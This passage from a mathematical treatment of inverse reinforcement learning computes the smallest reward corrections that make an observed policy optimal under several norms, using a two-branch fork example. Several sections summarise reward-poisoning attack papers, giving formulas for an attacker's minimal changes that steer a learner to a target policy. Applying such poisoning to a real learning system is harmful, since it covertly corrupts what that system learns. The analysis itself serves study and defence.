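|0.9 v(R) − v(D)| + max{0.9 v(L) − v(D), 0} + |1 − 0.1 v(L)| + |0.1 v(R)|.

The four terms belong to (D,right), (D,left), L and R. The first two vanish when L and R have the same value and v(D) is 0.9 times that value. If the common value is 10x, with x between 0 and 1, the last two terms are 1 − x and x, which add up to 1. Each x gives a smallest correction, which lowers r(L) by 1 − x and raises r(R) by x. The correction only lowers r(L) to 0 when x = 0, and only raises r(R) to 1 when x = 1. These two corrections have the same L1 norm but would describe different changes in what the agent values.

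No smallest correction changes the rewards at D, where the agent makes its choice. The dual solution has entries of 1 at L, −1 at R, 1/9 at (D,left) and −1/9 at (D,right). A smallest correction can change only rewards whose entries are at the limits of ±1, so it can change only those at L and R. The agent goes right only once, so correcting that reward alone would mean raising it by 9. A change to the reward at R counts again at every later step, so a smaller change is enough.

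This result depends on the discount. For a general γ, the competitor's lead is γ/(1 − γ), and so is the visit difference at L and R:

| Change | Gap closed per unit | Cost, γ = 0.3 | Cost, γ = 0.5 | Cost, γ = 0.9 | Cost, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise r(D,right) or lower r(D,left) | 1 | 0.43 | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| Lower r(L) or raise r(R) | γ/(1 − γ) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest change is downstream of the choice when the discount is above one half, and at D when it is below. At exactly one half, the required change is the same size for all four rewards. Most applications use discounts of 0.9 or more, well above one half, so the smallest change is downstream when the agent stays for good.

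Suppose instead that the agent leaves L or R with probability q after each step there and moves to a common end state. With a discount of 0.9 and q = 0.5, the visit difference at L is 0.9/0.55, or about 1.64. A correction at D then has an L1 norm of 1.64, and a correction at L or R still has a norm of 1. The correction at D is smaller only when q exceeds about 0.89. If q = 1, the agent spends a single step in L or R, and the correction at D has a norm of 0.9.

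The downstream changes are small because one number sets the reward of R at every step. If the reward function could vary with time, the L1 norm would count the change at each step separately. Raising the reward of R at step t alone would close the gap by only 0.9ᵗ per unit, less than the 1 per unit available at D. The smallest correction would then have size 9 and apply only to the choice at D. An analyst who uses the L1 norm with a stationary reward function therefore counts a lasting change in the worth of R as one change, however often that reward is received.

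Sharing a reward among several choices has the same effect as repetition. Suppose we replace D with three states, each with a choice between L and R, and the agent chooses R in all three. Correcting the choices one by one requires a change of 9 for each, or 27 in total. Raising r(R) by 1 corrects all three, and the smallest total change is still 1.

### Bonuses and penalties

Two admissible corrections require no search over v, and both have a use of their own.

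The penalty-only correction leaves every observed pair's reward unchanged. This fixes the value function as that of the observed policy under the nominal reward, so nothing remains to optimise. The correction lowers the reward of each unobserved pair with a positive residual by exactly that residual, which is the gain from taking the action once and then returning to the observed policy. In the fork, it lowers r(D,left) by 9.

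This correction appears in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), in which an attacker alters a learner's rewards so that the learner adopts a target policy. The paper proves that when the attacker cannot change the rewards of the target actions, the best attack lowers the rewards of other actions by an amount that depends on the state and action and includes an allowance for the margin by which the target policy must outperform other policies. This restriction suits an attacker who incurs a cost each time it alters a reward. The paper bounds the average cost using the number of times the learner picks a non-target action, so the attacker incurs no further cost once the learner settles on the target policy.

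*Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* (2025) separates the costs of the variables that are positive in the observed solution, which form its basis, from the costs of the others. In a Markov decision process, the basis consists of the observed pairs, one for each state, and their rewards alone determine v. In simplex terms, the penalty-only correction keeps the basic rewards fixed and changes only the nonbasic ones. The full L1 problem can also change the basic rewards, and therefore v, which may remove several violations at once.

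The bonus-only correction starts from the opposite end, with the optimal value function v* under the nominal reward. No residual is positive under v*, so no reward has to fall. The reward of each observed pair rises by

v*(s) − r0(s,a) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) v*(s'),

the loss from taking the observed action once and acting optimally afterwards. In the fork, r(D,right) rises by 9.

The same bonus appears in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024), where a principal offers an agent bonuses to change its behaviour. For example, a navigation app might want drivers to try less-used roads. The principal may only add to the agent's rewards, and the bonuses across all state-action pairs must sum to no more than a budget, which is an L1 limit. Choosing the policy and the bonuses together is NP-hard, but minimal correction avoids that difficulty because the observed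 behaviour fixes the policy.

For tree-shaped processes, where each state has only one predecessor, Ben-Porat and colleagues show that an efficient bonus leaves the agent exactly as well off as before. They also show that when moves are deterministic and the number of steps is limited, the smallest total bonus equals the gap in value between the agent's best policy and the desired one. In their small example, the agent's best route is worth 8 and another route is worth 7, so a bonus of 1 is enough to make the second route optimal.

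Neither result carries over to the fork, where the gap is 9 but the smallest total bonus is 1, added at R. When the analyst raises v(s') by 1 above its optimal value, the observed pair at s' needs an extra bonus of 1. Every observed pair that leads to s' needs a smaller bonus, because its next state is now worth more. These savings add up to γ times the expected number of arrivals at s' when one step is taken from each state. In a tree, that number never exceeds 1, so raising v above v* does not reduce the total. In the fork, both D and R lead to R, so the number of arrivals is 2. Each unit added to v(R) then saves 1.8 and reduces the total by 0.8. Raising v(R) from 0 to 10 reduces the total from 9 to 1.

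Random transitions can also make the total correction larger than the gap in value. In another example by Ben-Porat and colleagues, the first step leads to one of N states with equal probability. In state i, the desired action gives the agent cᵢ less reward than its alternative. The agent's expected loss from the desired policy is the average of the cᵢ, but the principal has to post a bonus of cᵢ in every state, so the total is their sum. The ratio formula gives the same result, because each visit difference is 1/N and dividing the lead by 1/N gives the sum.

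The L1 size of each ready-made correction is an upper bound on the smallest L1 size. Which bound is tighter depends on how the mistakes are arranged. If D had three actions leading to L instead of one, the penalty-only correction would have to lower the rewards of all three and would have L1 size 27, while raising r(D,right) would still have L1 size 9.

### Why the shortest-path theorem does not carry over

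For ordinary shortest paths, the bonus computed from the optimal values is always the smallest correction. Ahuja and Orlin consider a network with a cost on each arc and an observed path from a source to a destination. They prove that one shortest-path computation solves the inverse problem under the L1 norm. The solution lowers the cost of each arc that is on the observed path but not on the shortest path by that arc's reduced cost, and leaves all other costs unchanged.

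Suppose that the observed path has arcs of length 4 and 5 and the best path has two arcs of length 3. With each node valued by its remaining distance to the destination, the reduced cost of the first observed arc is 4 + 5 − 6 = 3, and that of the second is zero. The correction shortens the first arc from 4 to 1, so both paths have length 6. The total change is 3, the original difference between the two paths. Lengthening the best path by 3 would require the same total change, but it could leave a third path of length 7 or 8 as the shortest. Shortening the observed path avoids this problem because no other path can be shorter than 6 after the change.

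The proof relies on flows being 0 or 1. A path uses an arc either once or not at all, so the difference between any two paths has only −1, 0 and 1 as entries. The dual's limit of 1 on each entry therefore has no effect, and the best change is to switch entirely to the best path. The dual is then the original shortest-path problem, and the smallest correction equals the best path's whole lead. *A further study on inverse linear programming problems* gives very simple methods under the same condition, when the observed solution and one optimal solution are both 0–1 vectors.

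Discounted occupancies fail the condition. *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes* shows that, with deterministic moves and one start in each of n states, an action on the way to a cycle receives between 1 and n visits, and an action on a cycle between 1/(1 − γ) and n/(1 − γ). For three states and a discount of 0.9, these ranges are 1 to 3 and 10 to 30. Switching the fork's agent entirely from right to left moves 9 visits from R to L, which exceeds the limit of 1. The dual allows only one ninth of the switch, so its value is one ninth of the lead. Applying the theorem's recipe to the fork anyway would raise r(D,right) by 9, nine times the smallest correction.

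The location of the change can also differ. Suppose going right ended the process, so there was no R whose reward could rise. The only reward on the observed route would be r(D,right), which would have to rise by 9. The unique smallest correction would be to lower r(L) by 1, on the route the agent did not take. The shortest-path theorem never requires a change there.

Flows can also stop being 0 or 1 without repeated visits, when several paths share an arc. Ahuja and Orlin point out that the usual model of shortest paths from one source to many destinations adds all the traffic into a single flow, so an arc can carry several units. Their theorem then applies only if the modeller tracks each destination's flow separately. A Markov decision process with several starting states likewise adds together the visits from each start. In the earlier example, where three choices shared R, one unit of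 change in R would count three times even if the agent stayed there for a single undiscounted step.

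## The cheapest correction under the L-infinity norm

The L-infinity size of a correction is its largest single change. The analyst therefore looks for the value function v that makes the largest residual as small as possible. With δ(s,a) again standing for the Bellman residual under the nominal reward, the program is

minimise t, over t and v together,

subject to −t ≤ δ(s,a) ≤ t for every observed pair,

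δ(s,a) ≤ t for every unobserved pair.

Once the solver has found v, the residuals give the correction by the same rule as before. For 10 states and 4 actions, the problem has 11 unknowns and 50 inequalities, compared with 50 unknowns and 80 inequalities under the L1 norm.

Ahuja and Orlin call this the minimax inverse problem. For a general linear program, they look for the smallest bound on the reduced costs. The bound is again one-sided for a variable at its lower limit.

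In the daily choice with four actions, the person picks B, worth 0, over alternatives worth 1, 0.8 and 0.3. The smallest possible t is 0.5, with B rising to 0.5 and the best alternative falling to 0.5. The alternative worth 0.8 has to fall by at least 0.3, and the one worth 0.3 can stay the same. Under the L1 norm, the only change was to raise B to 1.

Every smallest correction under the L-infinity norm raises at least one reward by t and lowers at least one by t. Adding the same constant to all rewards never changes which policies are optimal. So if the largest decrease were t and the largest increase were smaller, adding a small constant to every reward would reduce the largest change and keep the behaviour optimal. A smallest correction under the L1 norm need not both raise and lower rewards, and in the fork there is one that only lowers r(L).

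### One limit on the total change in occupancy

The dual follows the same steps as under the L1 norm, with a different starting point. The largest of several numbers is also their largest weighted average. For a given v, the L-infinity size is therefore the largest value of Σ_s,a y(s,a) δ(s,a) when the absolute values of the y(s,a) add up to at most 1 and y is non-negative on unobserved pairs. The terms in v must cancel as before, which leaves

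maximise Σ_s,a r0(s,a) y(s,a)

subject to Σ_a y(s',a) = γ Σ_s,a P(s'|s,a) y(s,a) for every state s',

Σ_s,a |y(s,a)| ≤ 1, and y(s,a) ≥ 0 for every unobserved pair.

As Ahuja and Orlin point out, a single constraint on the total replaces the separate limits on each entry. The L1 dual lets the visits to each pair change by up to 1, while the L-infinity dual limits the sum of the changes over all pairs to 1.

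In the fork with one start in each state, a policy that goes left from D one time in twenty makes 0.05 more visits to (D,left) than the observed policy, 0.05 fewer to (D,right), 0.45 more to L and 0.45 fewer to R. These differences add up to 1 in absolute value, which is the whole allowance. Under the nominal reward, this policy earns 0.45 more than the observed policy, which equals the L-infinity size of the smallest correction.

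As under the L1 norm, a feasible y proves that no smaller correction exists. Only the last step of the proof differs. The absolute values of the entries of y sum to at most 1, so the gain cannot exceed the largest change in any reward.

When the process can start in any state, the dual turns into a ratio:

smallest L-infinity size = the maximum, over competing policies, of (lead under r0) / (sum of absolute visit differences).

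The L1 formula had the same numerator, but divided it by the single largest visit difference.

### Why the change is spread out

Suppose there is only one competitor. Changing a pair's reward by up to t in the helpful direction reduces the gap by at most t times the pair's absolute visit difference. Together, the pairs can reduce the gap by at most t times the sum of these differences, and they do so only if every reward with a non-zero visit difference changes by the full t. If one of these rewards changed by less, others would have to change by more, which would raise the maximum. The minimal correction therefore changes the reward of every pair that the two policies visit unequally often by t, however small the difference in visits.

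In the fork, the lead is 9 and the absolute visit differences (1 for each action at D, 9 for each of L and R) add up to 20, so t = 9/20 = 0.45. The corrected rewards are 0.45 for going right, −0.45 for going left, 0.45 per step in R and 0.55 per step in L. Going right is then worth 0.45 + 9 × 0.45 = 4.5, and going left is worth −0.45 + 9 × 0.55 = 4.5. Every other correction changes at least one reward by more than 0.45.

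*Accelerated alternating minimization algorithm for low-rank approximations in the Chebyshev norm* (Morozov, Zheltkov and Osinsky, 2024) gives the same ratio for any linear system of n + 1 equations in n unknowns, provided that any n of the equations determine the unknowns. The smallest achievable value of the largest error is |q·a| divided by the sum of the absolute entries of q, where a is the right-hand side and q is the combination of equations that eliminates the unknowns. In the fork, which has four pairs and three unknown state values, q is the visit difference and a is the list of nominal rewards.

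For a general discount γ, the fork's lead is γ/(1 − γ) and its absolute visit differences add up to 2/(1 − γ), so t = γ/2. The largest change therefore stays below 0.5. All four rewards change at every discount, whereas under the L1 norm the change shifted from D to the absorbing states when the discount passed one half.

How the analyst divides the reward into entries also affects the two corrections differently. When the reward of R could vary with time, the smallest L1 correction moved from R to D and grew from 1 to 9. The L-infinity correction stays at 0.45, because splitting the 9 visits to R into 0.9 + 0.81 + … leaves their sum unchanged. Giving D three actions that lead to L, instead of one, also leaves t at 0.45, because all three rewards fall by 0.45 and the norm counts only the largest change.

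With several competitors, the dual solution shows which rewards must change. Every smallest correction lowers a reward by exactly t where y(s,a) is positive and raises it by exactly t where y(s,a) is negative. Where y(s,a) is zero, the reward may change by less or not at all.

A larger example shows how the smallest correction can leave a middle reward unchanged. Three absorbing states give rewards of 0, 1 and 2 per step. From one choice state, the agent goes to the state with reward 0 although it could go to the one with reward 1. From another, it goes to the state with reward 1 although it could go to the one with reward 2. Correcting either mistake alone would require a t of 0.45, as in the fork. But correcting the first mistake calls for a smaller reward in the middle state, and correcting the second calls for a larger one. The smallest correction leaves that reward at 1 and changes each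 of the other six by 18/22, or about 0.82.

The competitor that proves this is optimal deviates equally often at both choice states, so the visit differences cancel in the middle state. Its lead is 18 for each pair of deviations, and its absolute visit differences add up to 22. If the process starts nine times as often at one choice state as at the other, only a randomized policy can deviate equally often at both. The maximum in the ratio formula must therefore be taken over randomized policies as well, as under the L1 norm.

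### The fork under three norms

The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes, lies between the other two. Burton and Toint used this least-squares measure for road networks. With one competitor, the smallest L2 correction is proportional to the visit difference. In the fork, the squared differences add up to 1 + 1 + 81 + 81 = 164, so each change is 9/164 times the visit difference, or about 0.05 at each of the two actions in D and 0.49 at L and R.

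| Corrected reward | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(D,right) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| r(D,left) | 0 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| r(R) | x | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| r(L) | x | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Sum of changes | 1 | 1.10 | 1.80 |
| Largest change | 0.5 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

In the L1 column, x can be any number from 0 to 1, because all these values give the same sum of changes. With x = 0.5, the largest change is 0.5. The L-infinity solution reduces this to the minimum of 0.45 by changing both rewards at D as much as those at L and R, which raises the sum of the changes from 1 to 1.8. The two rewards at D supply only 2 of the 20 units of visit difference, so changing them does little to explain the behaviour.

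*Quadrature as a least-squares and minimax problem* (2012) explains that when a system has one more equation than unknowns, the L-infinity solution, which has the smallest maximum error, is easy to obtain from the least-squares (L2) solution. The errors keep their signs and all take the same size, which is the sum of the squared least-squares errors divided by the sum of their absolute values. For the fork, this is 0.494/1.098 = 0.45.

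### Shortest paths under the L-infinity norm

On a network, if the observed route and a competing route share no arcs, switching between them changes the use of each of their arcs by 1. The sum of absolute differences is then the number of arcs on the two routes, so the ratio is the saving per arc. Ahuja and Orlin show that the inverse of a minimum-cost flow problem under the L-infinity norm reduces to finding a cycle with the smallest average cost per arc. The cycle runs forward along the competing route and backward along the observed one.

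In the earlier example, the observed path has arcs of length 4 and 5, and the best path has two arcs of length 3. The best path is shorter by 3, and the correction spreads this difference evenly over the four arcs, so t = 0.75. Each observed arc shrinks by 0.75 and each arc of the best path grows by the same amount, which gives both paths length 7.5. Under the L1 norm, the correction changed a single arc by 3.

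We now add a direct road of length 6.5. It is longer than the best path, but switching to it saves 2.5 over only three arcs, or about 0.83 per arc, so the direct road determines t. Under the L-infinity norm, the best competing path does not always determine t, because a route with fewer arcs leaves fewer arcs over which to spread the change.

*Newton-type algorithms for inverse optimization I* (Bérczi, Mendoza-Cadena and Varga, 2023) proves the ratio formula for problems where a solution is a set of elements, such as the arcs of a path. It also turns the formula into an algorithm that needs only a solver for the forward problem. In this example, the algorithm would start with the best path and change every arc by t = 0.75. The direct road would then have length 7.25, still shorter than the observed path at 7.5. Dividing the remaining gap of 0.25 by three arcs adds 0.083 to t. At t = 0.833,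 no route is shorter than the observed one, and the algorithm stops.

Another of their results allows the algorithm to change every arc at once. When the individual changes have no limits and equal weight, one of the smallest corrections lowers the cost of every element of the observed solution by t and raises the cost of every other element by t. Many of these changes may be unnecessary, but none makes the observed solution worse relative to a competitor, because a competitor can't use the observed solution's elements more than that solution does, or use other elements less.

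This pattern fails in a Markov decision process. The observed policy stays in L once it is there, so L belongs to an observed pair, but the competitor that goes left from D visits L more often. Raising the rewards of all three observed pairs in the fork by t and lowering r(D,left) by t would close the gap by only 2t, because the increases at L and R cancel. The correction would then need t = 4.5, ten times the minimum.

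### How many rewards move by the full amount

For a process with n states, the program has n + 1 unknowns, one value per state and t. At a corner of the feasible set, at least n + 1 of the inequalities hold with equality. When t is positive, a residual cannot equal both t and −t, so each of these equalities belongs to a different pair. A corner solution therefore changes at least n + 1 rewards by the full t.

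For 10 states and 4 actions, that is at least 11 of the 40 rewards. For the fork it is all four, and for the example with three absorbing states it is six out of seven, so the bound is exact in both cases. Under the L1 norm, by contrast, at least n rewards could always keep their nominal values.

The same fact is well known in approximation theory. If no two data points share a horizontal position, a straight line fitted to minimise the largest error has that error at three or more points, because a line has two unknowns. *The L_q-weighted dual programming of the linear Chebyshev approximation* (2023) derives the version for polynomials from a corner solution of the dual linear program.

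*Vector Space and Matrix Methods in Signal and System Theory* (2019) states, citing a book by Cheney, that every minimax solution with N unknowns has at least N + 1 errors of maximal size. This claim is too strong for Markov decision processes. Morozov and colleagues include the condition it needs, that every subsystem of N equations has a unique solution. Under this condition, the minimax solution is also unique.

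The fork meets the condition, but many processes don't. Suppose that no other state leads to D and that the other states have many actions in total. Then one can choose as many pairs as there are states without using any equation that contains the value of D, so the chosen equations cannot determine that value. When the condition fails, there may be many smallest corrections, and some may change fewer than n + 1 rewards by the full t.

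### An unconnected state

We can add to the fork a state U that the agent cannot reach from D, L or R and cannot leave. U has one action and a nominal reward of 5 per step. Its reward does not affect the choice at D, and staying in U is optimal whatever that reward is, so there is no reason to change it.

The program still allows r(U) to change, because it requires only that the residual 5 − 0.1 v(U) lie between −t and t. The fork already forces t up to 0.45, so r'(U) can take any value from 4.55 to 5.45 without raising t further. Under the L1 norm, r(U) would stay at 5, since any change there would add to the total.

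There are now four states and five state-action pairs, so at a corner solution all five rewards change by the full 0.45. A solver that returns corner solutions, such as the simplex method, must therefore change r(U) to either 4.55 or 5.45. An analyst who reads the output as a table of changed values would see a change in U as large as the one in R.

An interior-point method can return a different solution. According to Gurobi's *Determine the solution from the optimal facet in LP*, when there are several optimal solutions, Gurobi's barrier method ends at the analytic centre of the optimal set. This is the point that maximises the product of the slacks in the remaining inequalities. For U, it is the midpoint of the interval, which leaves the reward at 5. To get this solution, the user has to switch off crossover, a final step that moves the answer to a corner.

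Stopping at the centre doesn't always remove needless changes. Suppose U has a second action that also stays in U and has reward 3, while the observed action still has reward 5. The second action adds an inequality on v(U) from one side only, which shifts the centre. In the program above, the barrier method would then raise the observed reward in U by about 0.04.

The dual solution separates needed changes from unneeded ones. In the fork with U, its entries are 1/20 at (D,left), −1/20 at (D,right), 9/20 at L, −9/20 at R and 0 at U. Every smallest correction must change each reward with a non-zero entry by 0.45. Because the entry at U is zero, the bound of 0.45 does not depend on that reward.

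The same looseness affects real but smaller mistakes. Suppose the process has two separate forks, and L assigns a reward of 1 in one and 0.2 in the other. On its own, the fork with the smaller reward would need changes of only 1.8/20 = 0.09. In the joint program t is 0.45, and a corner solution changes at least seven of the eight rewards by that amount, including at least three in the fork where 0.09 would have been enough. The L-infinity norm determines the correction only where the behaviour is hardest to explain, so the analyst needs a second criterion to remove needless changes elsewhere.

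### Bounds from the action values

An analyst can estimate the size of the correction before solving the inverse problem. The action value Q0(s,a) is the nominal reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards. For each state, the analyst subtracts the observed action's value from the highest action value among the unobserved actions, then adds the margin. Δ is the largest result over all states, or zero if none is positive. In the fork, going left has an action value of 9 and going right has 0, so Δ is 9 without a margin and 10 with a margin of 1.

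Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, study reward changes in a data set from which a learner estimates the rewards and transitions. With one record for each state-action pair, the recorded rewards form an ordinary reward table. Their Theorem 2 then says that the smallest possible largest change satisfies

(1 − γ)Δ/2 ≤ t ≤ (1 + γ)Δ/2.

The lower bound holds because closing a gap of Δ between two action values requires at least one of them to change by at least Δ/2. If no reward changes by more than t, no action value can change by more than t + γt + γ²t + … = t/(1 − γ). So t must be at least (1 − γ)Δ/2.

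With a margin of 1 and a discount of 0.9, the lower bound for the fork is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The correction must now close a gap of 10 instead of 9, so t = 10/20 = 0.5, which equals the bound. The fork attains the bound because its two policies, going left and going right, have no state-action pair in common. Each policy's occupancies add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so the absolute differences between two policies' occupancies add up to at most 20, and they reach 20 only when the policies share no state-action pair.

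For the upper bound, Ma and colleagues construct an admissible reward. They raise the action values of all observed pairs by Δ/2, lower those of all unobserved pairs by Δ/2, and work out which rewards produce these values. A reward is its action value minus the discounted value of the next state. The first term changes by at most Δ/2 and the second by at most γΔ/2, so the reward changes by at most (1+γ)Δ/2. In the fork with margin 1, the construction lowers r(D,left) by 9.5, which is exactly the upper bound and 19 times the minimum. The change is this large because staying at L is an observed pair, so the construction raises the value of L from 10 to 15 and must lower r(D,left) further to offset that increase.

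A tighter upper bound comes from starting with the bonus-only correction and lowering the unobserved rewards by as much as the margin requires. All of these changes lie in an interval no wider than Δ. Adding a constant to every reward centres the interval on zero without affecting any choice, so t is at most Δ/2. For the fork with margin 1, the upper bound falls from 9.5 to 5.

The daily choice between A and B attains the tighter bound. Taking B once lowers the total reward by 1, so without a margin, Δ is 1, and the smallest correction changes each reward by 0.5. At a discount of 0.9, the smallest corrections for the same Δ can therefore differ by a factor of ten. The correction is largest relative to Δ when the person repeats the mistake every day, and smallest when a single choice commits the agent to one stream of rewards over another.

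## Weights, restrictions and margins

The corrections so far have given equal weight to changes in every reward, allowed every reward to rise or fall, and required only that the observed policy tie with its best competitor. An analyst can change any of these choices and still solve the problem as a linear program. In the fork, these choices can matter more than the norm.

### Weighting the changes

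An analyst who trusts some nominal rewards more than others can multiply each change by a weight w(s,a), larger for the more trusted rewards, before taking the sum or the maximum. Ahuja and Orlin include such weights in both of their linear programs. Under the L1 norm, the objective becomes Σ w(s,a) u(s,a). Under the L-infinity norm, t/w(s,a) replaces t in the inequalities for each pair.

In the dual problems, the weights determine how far visits may depart from the observed ones. The L1 dual limits each |y(s,a)| to w(s,a) instead of 1, and the L-infinity dual limits the sum of |y(s,a)|/w(s,a) to 1. When the process can start in any state, the ratio formulas become

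smallest weighted L1 size = the maximum, over competing policies, of (lead under r0) / (largest value of |visit difference|/w),

smallest weighted L-infinity size = the maximum, over competing policies, of (lead under r0) / (sum of |visit difference|/w).

Suppose that in the fork the two pairs at D have weight 1, and L and R have weight 9. Raising r(D,right) by 9 then has weighted L1 size 9, and so does raising r(R) by 1, because that change is multiplied by 9. Every other single-reward correction also has size 9, as does any mixture of these corrections, so changing rewards downstream of the choice no longer gives a smaller correction. Under the weighted L-infinity norm, the minimum size is 9/4 = 2.25. The rewards at D move by 2.25 and those at L and R by 2.25/9 = 0.25, whereas without weights all four moved by 0.45.

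These weights can arise from data. Ma and colleagues add up the changes over the records in a data set, so under the L1 norm a pair with nine records has nine times the weight of a pair with one. Two ten-step runs of the fork, one to each side, contain one record of each choice at D and nine records each of staying in L and in R, which gives the weights above. When they use the L-infinity norm, the number of records has no effect, because they measure only the largest change to any record.

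Weighting by reliability gives different weights. The standard error of an average of n independent records shrinks with the square root of n, so a reward estimated from nine records is three times as precise as one estimated from a single record. With weights of 1 and 3, correcting L or R has a weighted size of 3 under the L1 norm, and correcting D still has a weighted size of 9. For the L-infinity norm, a natural weight is the inverse of a tolerance, the largest error the analyst considers plausible for that reward. The behaviour then has a plausible explanation exactly when the minimal weighted size is at most 1.

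An infinite weight fixes a reward, while a zero weight lets it change without adding to the correction's weighted norm. If R has zero weight, the fork's correction has weighted norm zero. The dual also gives zero, because it allows no change in visits to a pair with zero weight, and any competitor in the fork that differs from the observed policy changes the visits to R.

Weights also complicate the shortest-path problem. Without them, the best L1 correction shortens only arcs on the observed path. Suppose the observed path has length 9, the best path has length 6, a direct road has length 7, and these three routes share no arcs. If each observed arc has weight 3 and all other arcs have weight 1, shortening the observed path by 3 costs 9, while lengthening the best path by 3 and the direct road by 2 costs 5. A single shortest-path computation can't find this correction, because the correction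 also depends on the second-best route. Ahuja and Orlin show that the weighted problem is a minimum-cost flow problem.

### Limits on which rewards may change

Sometimes the analyst knows in which direction the rewards could have changed. For example, a road planner who can charge tolls but not pay subsidies can only make roads more expensive. Other limits fix certain rewards or force several to be equal. The table gives the smallest corrections of the fork under different limits, without weights.

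| Permitted changes | L1 size | L-infinity size |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 1 | 0.45 |
| Increases only | 1 | 0.9 |
| Rewards at D only | 9 | 4.5 |
| Unobserved pairs only | 9 | 9 |
| One reward per state | 1 | 0.5 |

If rewards may only rise, the L1 correction raises r(R) by 1. The L-infinity correction raises r(D,right) and r(R) by 0.9 each, since 0.9 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.

If rewards may only rise, the minimal L-infinity size doubles from 0.45 to 0.9, and it doubles in every Markov decision process. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the optimal policies. Adding t to every reward therefore turns an unrestricted correction with changes between −t and t into one with changes between 0 and 2t. Conversely, subtracting half the largest increase from every reward turns an increase-only correction into an unrestricted one of half the size. The size also doubles if rewards may only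 fall.

No such rule holds for the L1 norm, because it sums the absolute changes, so adding a constant to many rewards makes the correction large. In the variant where going right ended the process, the smallest correction lowered r(L) by 1. If rewards could only rise in that variant, r(D,right) would have to rise by 9.

An analyst may also know the range of possible rewards. If all rewards in the fork must lie between 0 and 1, the L1 size is still 1. But r(D,left) is already at its minimum, so under the L-infinity norm the other three rewards must each move by 9/19, or about 0.47. A solution always exists if the range includes some constant reward, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal. If individual rewards are fixed, a solution may not exist. For example, if the analyst fixed the other three rewards in the fork and required r(D,left) to be at least −5, there would be no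 admissible reward.

### Fixing the rewards of observed pairs

The penalty-only correction leaves the reward of every observed pair unchanged. In the fork, these pairs include staying in L, the only action available there. Only r(D,left) can change, and it must fall by 9 whatever the norm.

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, study this restriction for the attacker introduced earlier, who may now change transitions as well as rewards. For rewards alone, *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, the earlier conference version, gives the answer in closed form. A neighbour of the observed policy follows it everywhere except in one state s, where it always takes another action a. The score of a policy is its expected total reward multiplied by 1 − γ, and visits are scaled in the same way. The smallest correction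 lowers r0(s,a) by

χ(s,a) = max{ 0, (neighbour's score − observed policy's score + margin) / (neighbour's visits to s) }.

The conference version proves the formula for long-run average reward, and the extended paper covers discounting. For the fork started at D, going left scores 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, going right scores 0, and the visits to D are 0.1. Without a margin, χ(D,left) is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

Dividing by visits converts a difference between whole policies into a difference per decision. Each time the neighbour reaches s, it takes action a instead of the observed action and gains the same amount, which is the Bellman residual under the observed policy's value function. The formula therefore reproduces the penalty-only correction. Since the observed rewards are fixed, all the state values are fixed too, and each unobserved pair has a requirement independent of the others. Lowering each unobserved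 pair's reward by exactly its χ therefore minimises all the norms at once.

For the fork, the restricted correction is nine times as large as the unrestricted one under the L1 norm and twenty times as large under the L-infinity norm. Rakhsha and colleagues likewise found, in tests on small chains and navigation problems, that leaving the target actions alone could require the attacker to make much larger changes.

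The same χ also gives a lower bound on the unrestricted correction. Let α be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs. It is 1 if every action in every state leads to the same distribution, and 0 if some two pairs never lead to the same state. When only rewards can change, the bound that Rakhsha and colleagues prove becomes

(1 − γ + γα)/2 × (the largest χ without a margin).

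The bound applies to the L-infinity size, and therefore to the L1 size, which is never smaller. In the fork, staying in L and staying in R have no overlap, so α = 0 and the bound is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. The daily choice between A and B has only one state, so α = 1 and the bound is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. In each example, the bound equals the size of the smallest L-infinity correction. The overlap accounts for the factor of ten between the two examples in the previous section.

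### Rewards that depend on the state or on features

Many models assign a reward to each state regardless of the action. The reward at D is then the same whether the agent goes left or right, so changing it cannot affect the choice, and the fork's constraint reduces to r'(R) ≥ r'(L). Under the L1 norm, closing the gap still takes a total change of 1 at L and R. The L-infinity correction sets both rewards to 0.5, changing each by 0.5, which is only slightly more than the 0.45 possible with separate rewards for each action.

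In other processes, this restriction removes every informative explanation. For example, suppose an agent can stay in its current state or move to the other at every step, and it always moves between the two states, A and B. The immediate reward is the same whether it stays or moves, so always moving is optimal only if each state is worth at least as much as the other. The two states must therefore have equal values and equal rewards. If the nominal reward is 1 in A and 0 in B, every smallest correction makes the agent indifferent between all courses of action.

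A smaller correction is possible if each action can have its own reward. An agent that always moves would gain 9/19, or about 0.47, by staying in A once and then resuming the pattern. Lowering the reward for staying in A by that amount makes always moving optimal, and A is still worth more than B. The state-only correction has an L1 size of 1 and removes the difference between the states.

The general condition follows from how often the observed policy visits each state, because its total under a state-only reward depends linearly on those visits. If the observed visits lie strictly inside the set that policies can achieve, the agent could shift its visits in any direction, including any that would increase the total. So such behaviour can be optimal only if the reward gives every policy the same total. The agent that always moves is an example. If it starts in either state with equal probability,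 it spends half its discounted time in each, and other policies could spend more time in A or more in B.

The same reasoning applies when the reward is a weighted sum of features, with each policy's discounted feature totals in place of its visits. This is why only a multiplier of zero was admissible in the earlier single-feature example.

Even when informative rewards exist, the closest admissible reward may be trivial. Suppose that the only feature in the fork is a stay in L, with nominal weight 1. Any negative weight makes going right strictly optimal, but the closest admissible weight is zero. With one feature, the closest admissible weight is zero whenever the nominal weight is inadmissible, because the admissible weights form a half-line ending at zero, or zero alone. With several features, the result also depends on their units. Recording a distance in kilometres instead of metres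 multiplies its weight by 1,000, so the same change in reward would be 1,000 times larger under an unweighted norm on the feature weights. Applying the norm to the change in the reward table instead avoids this problem.

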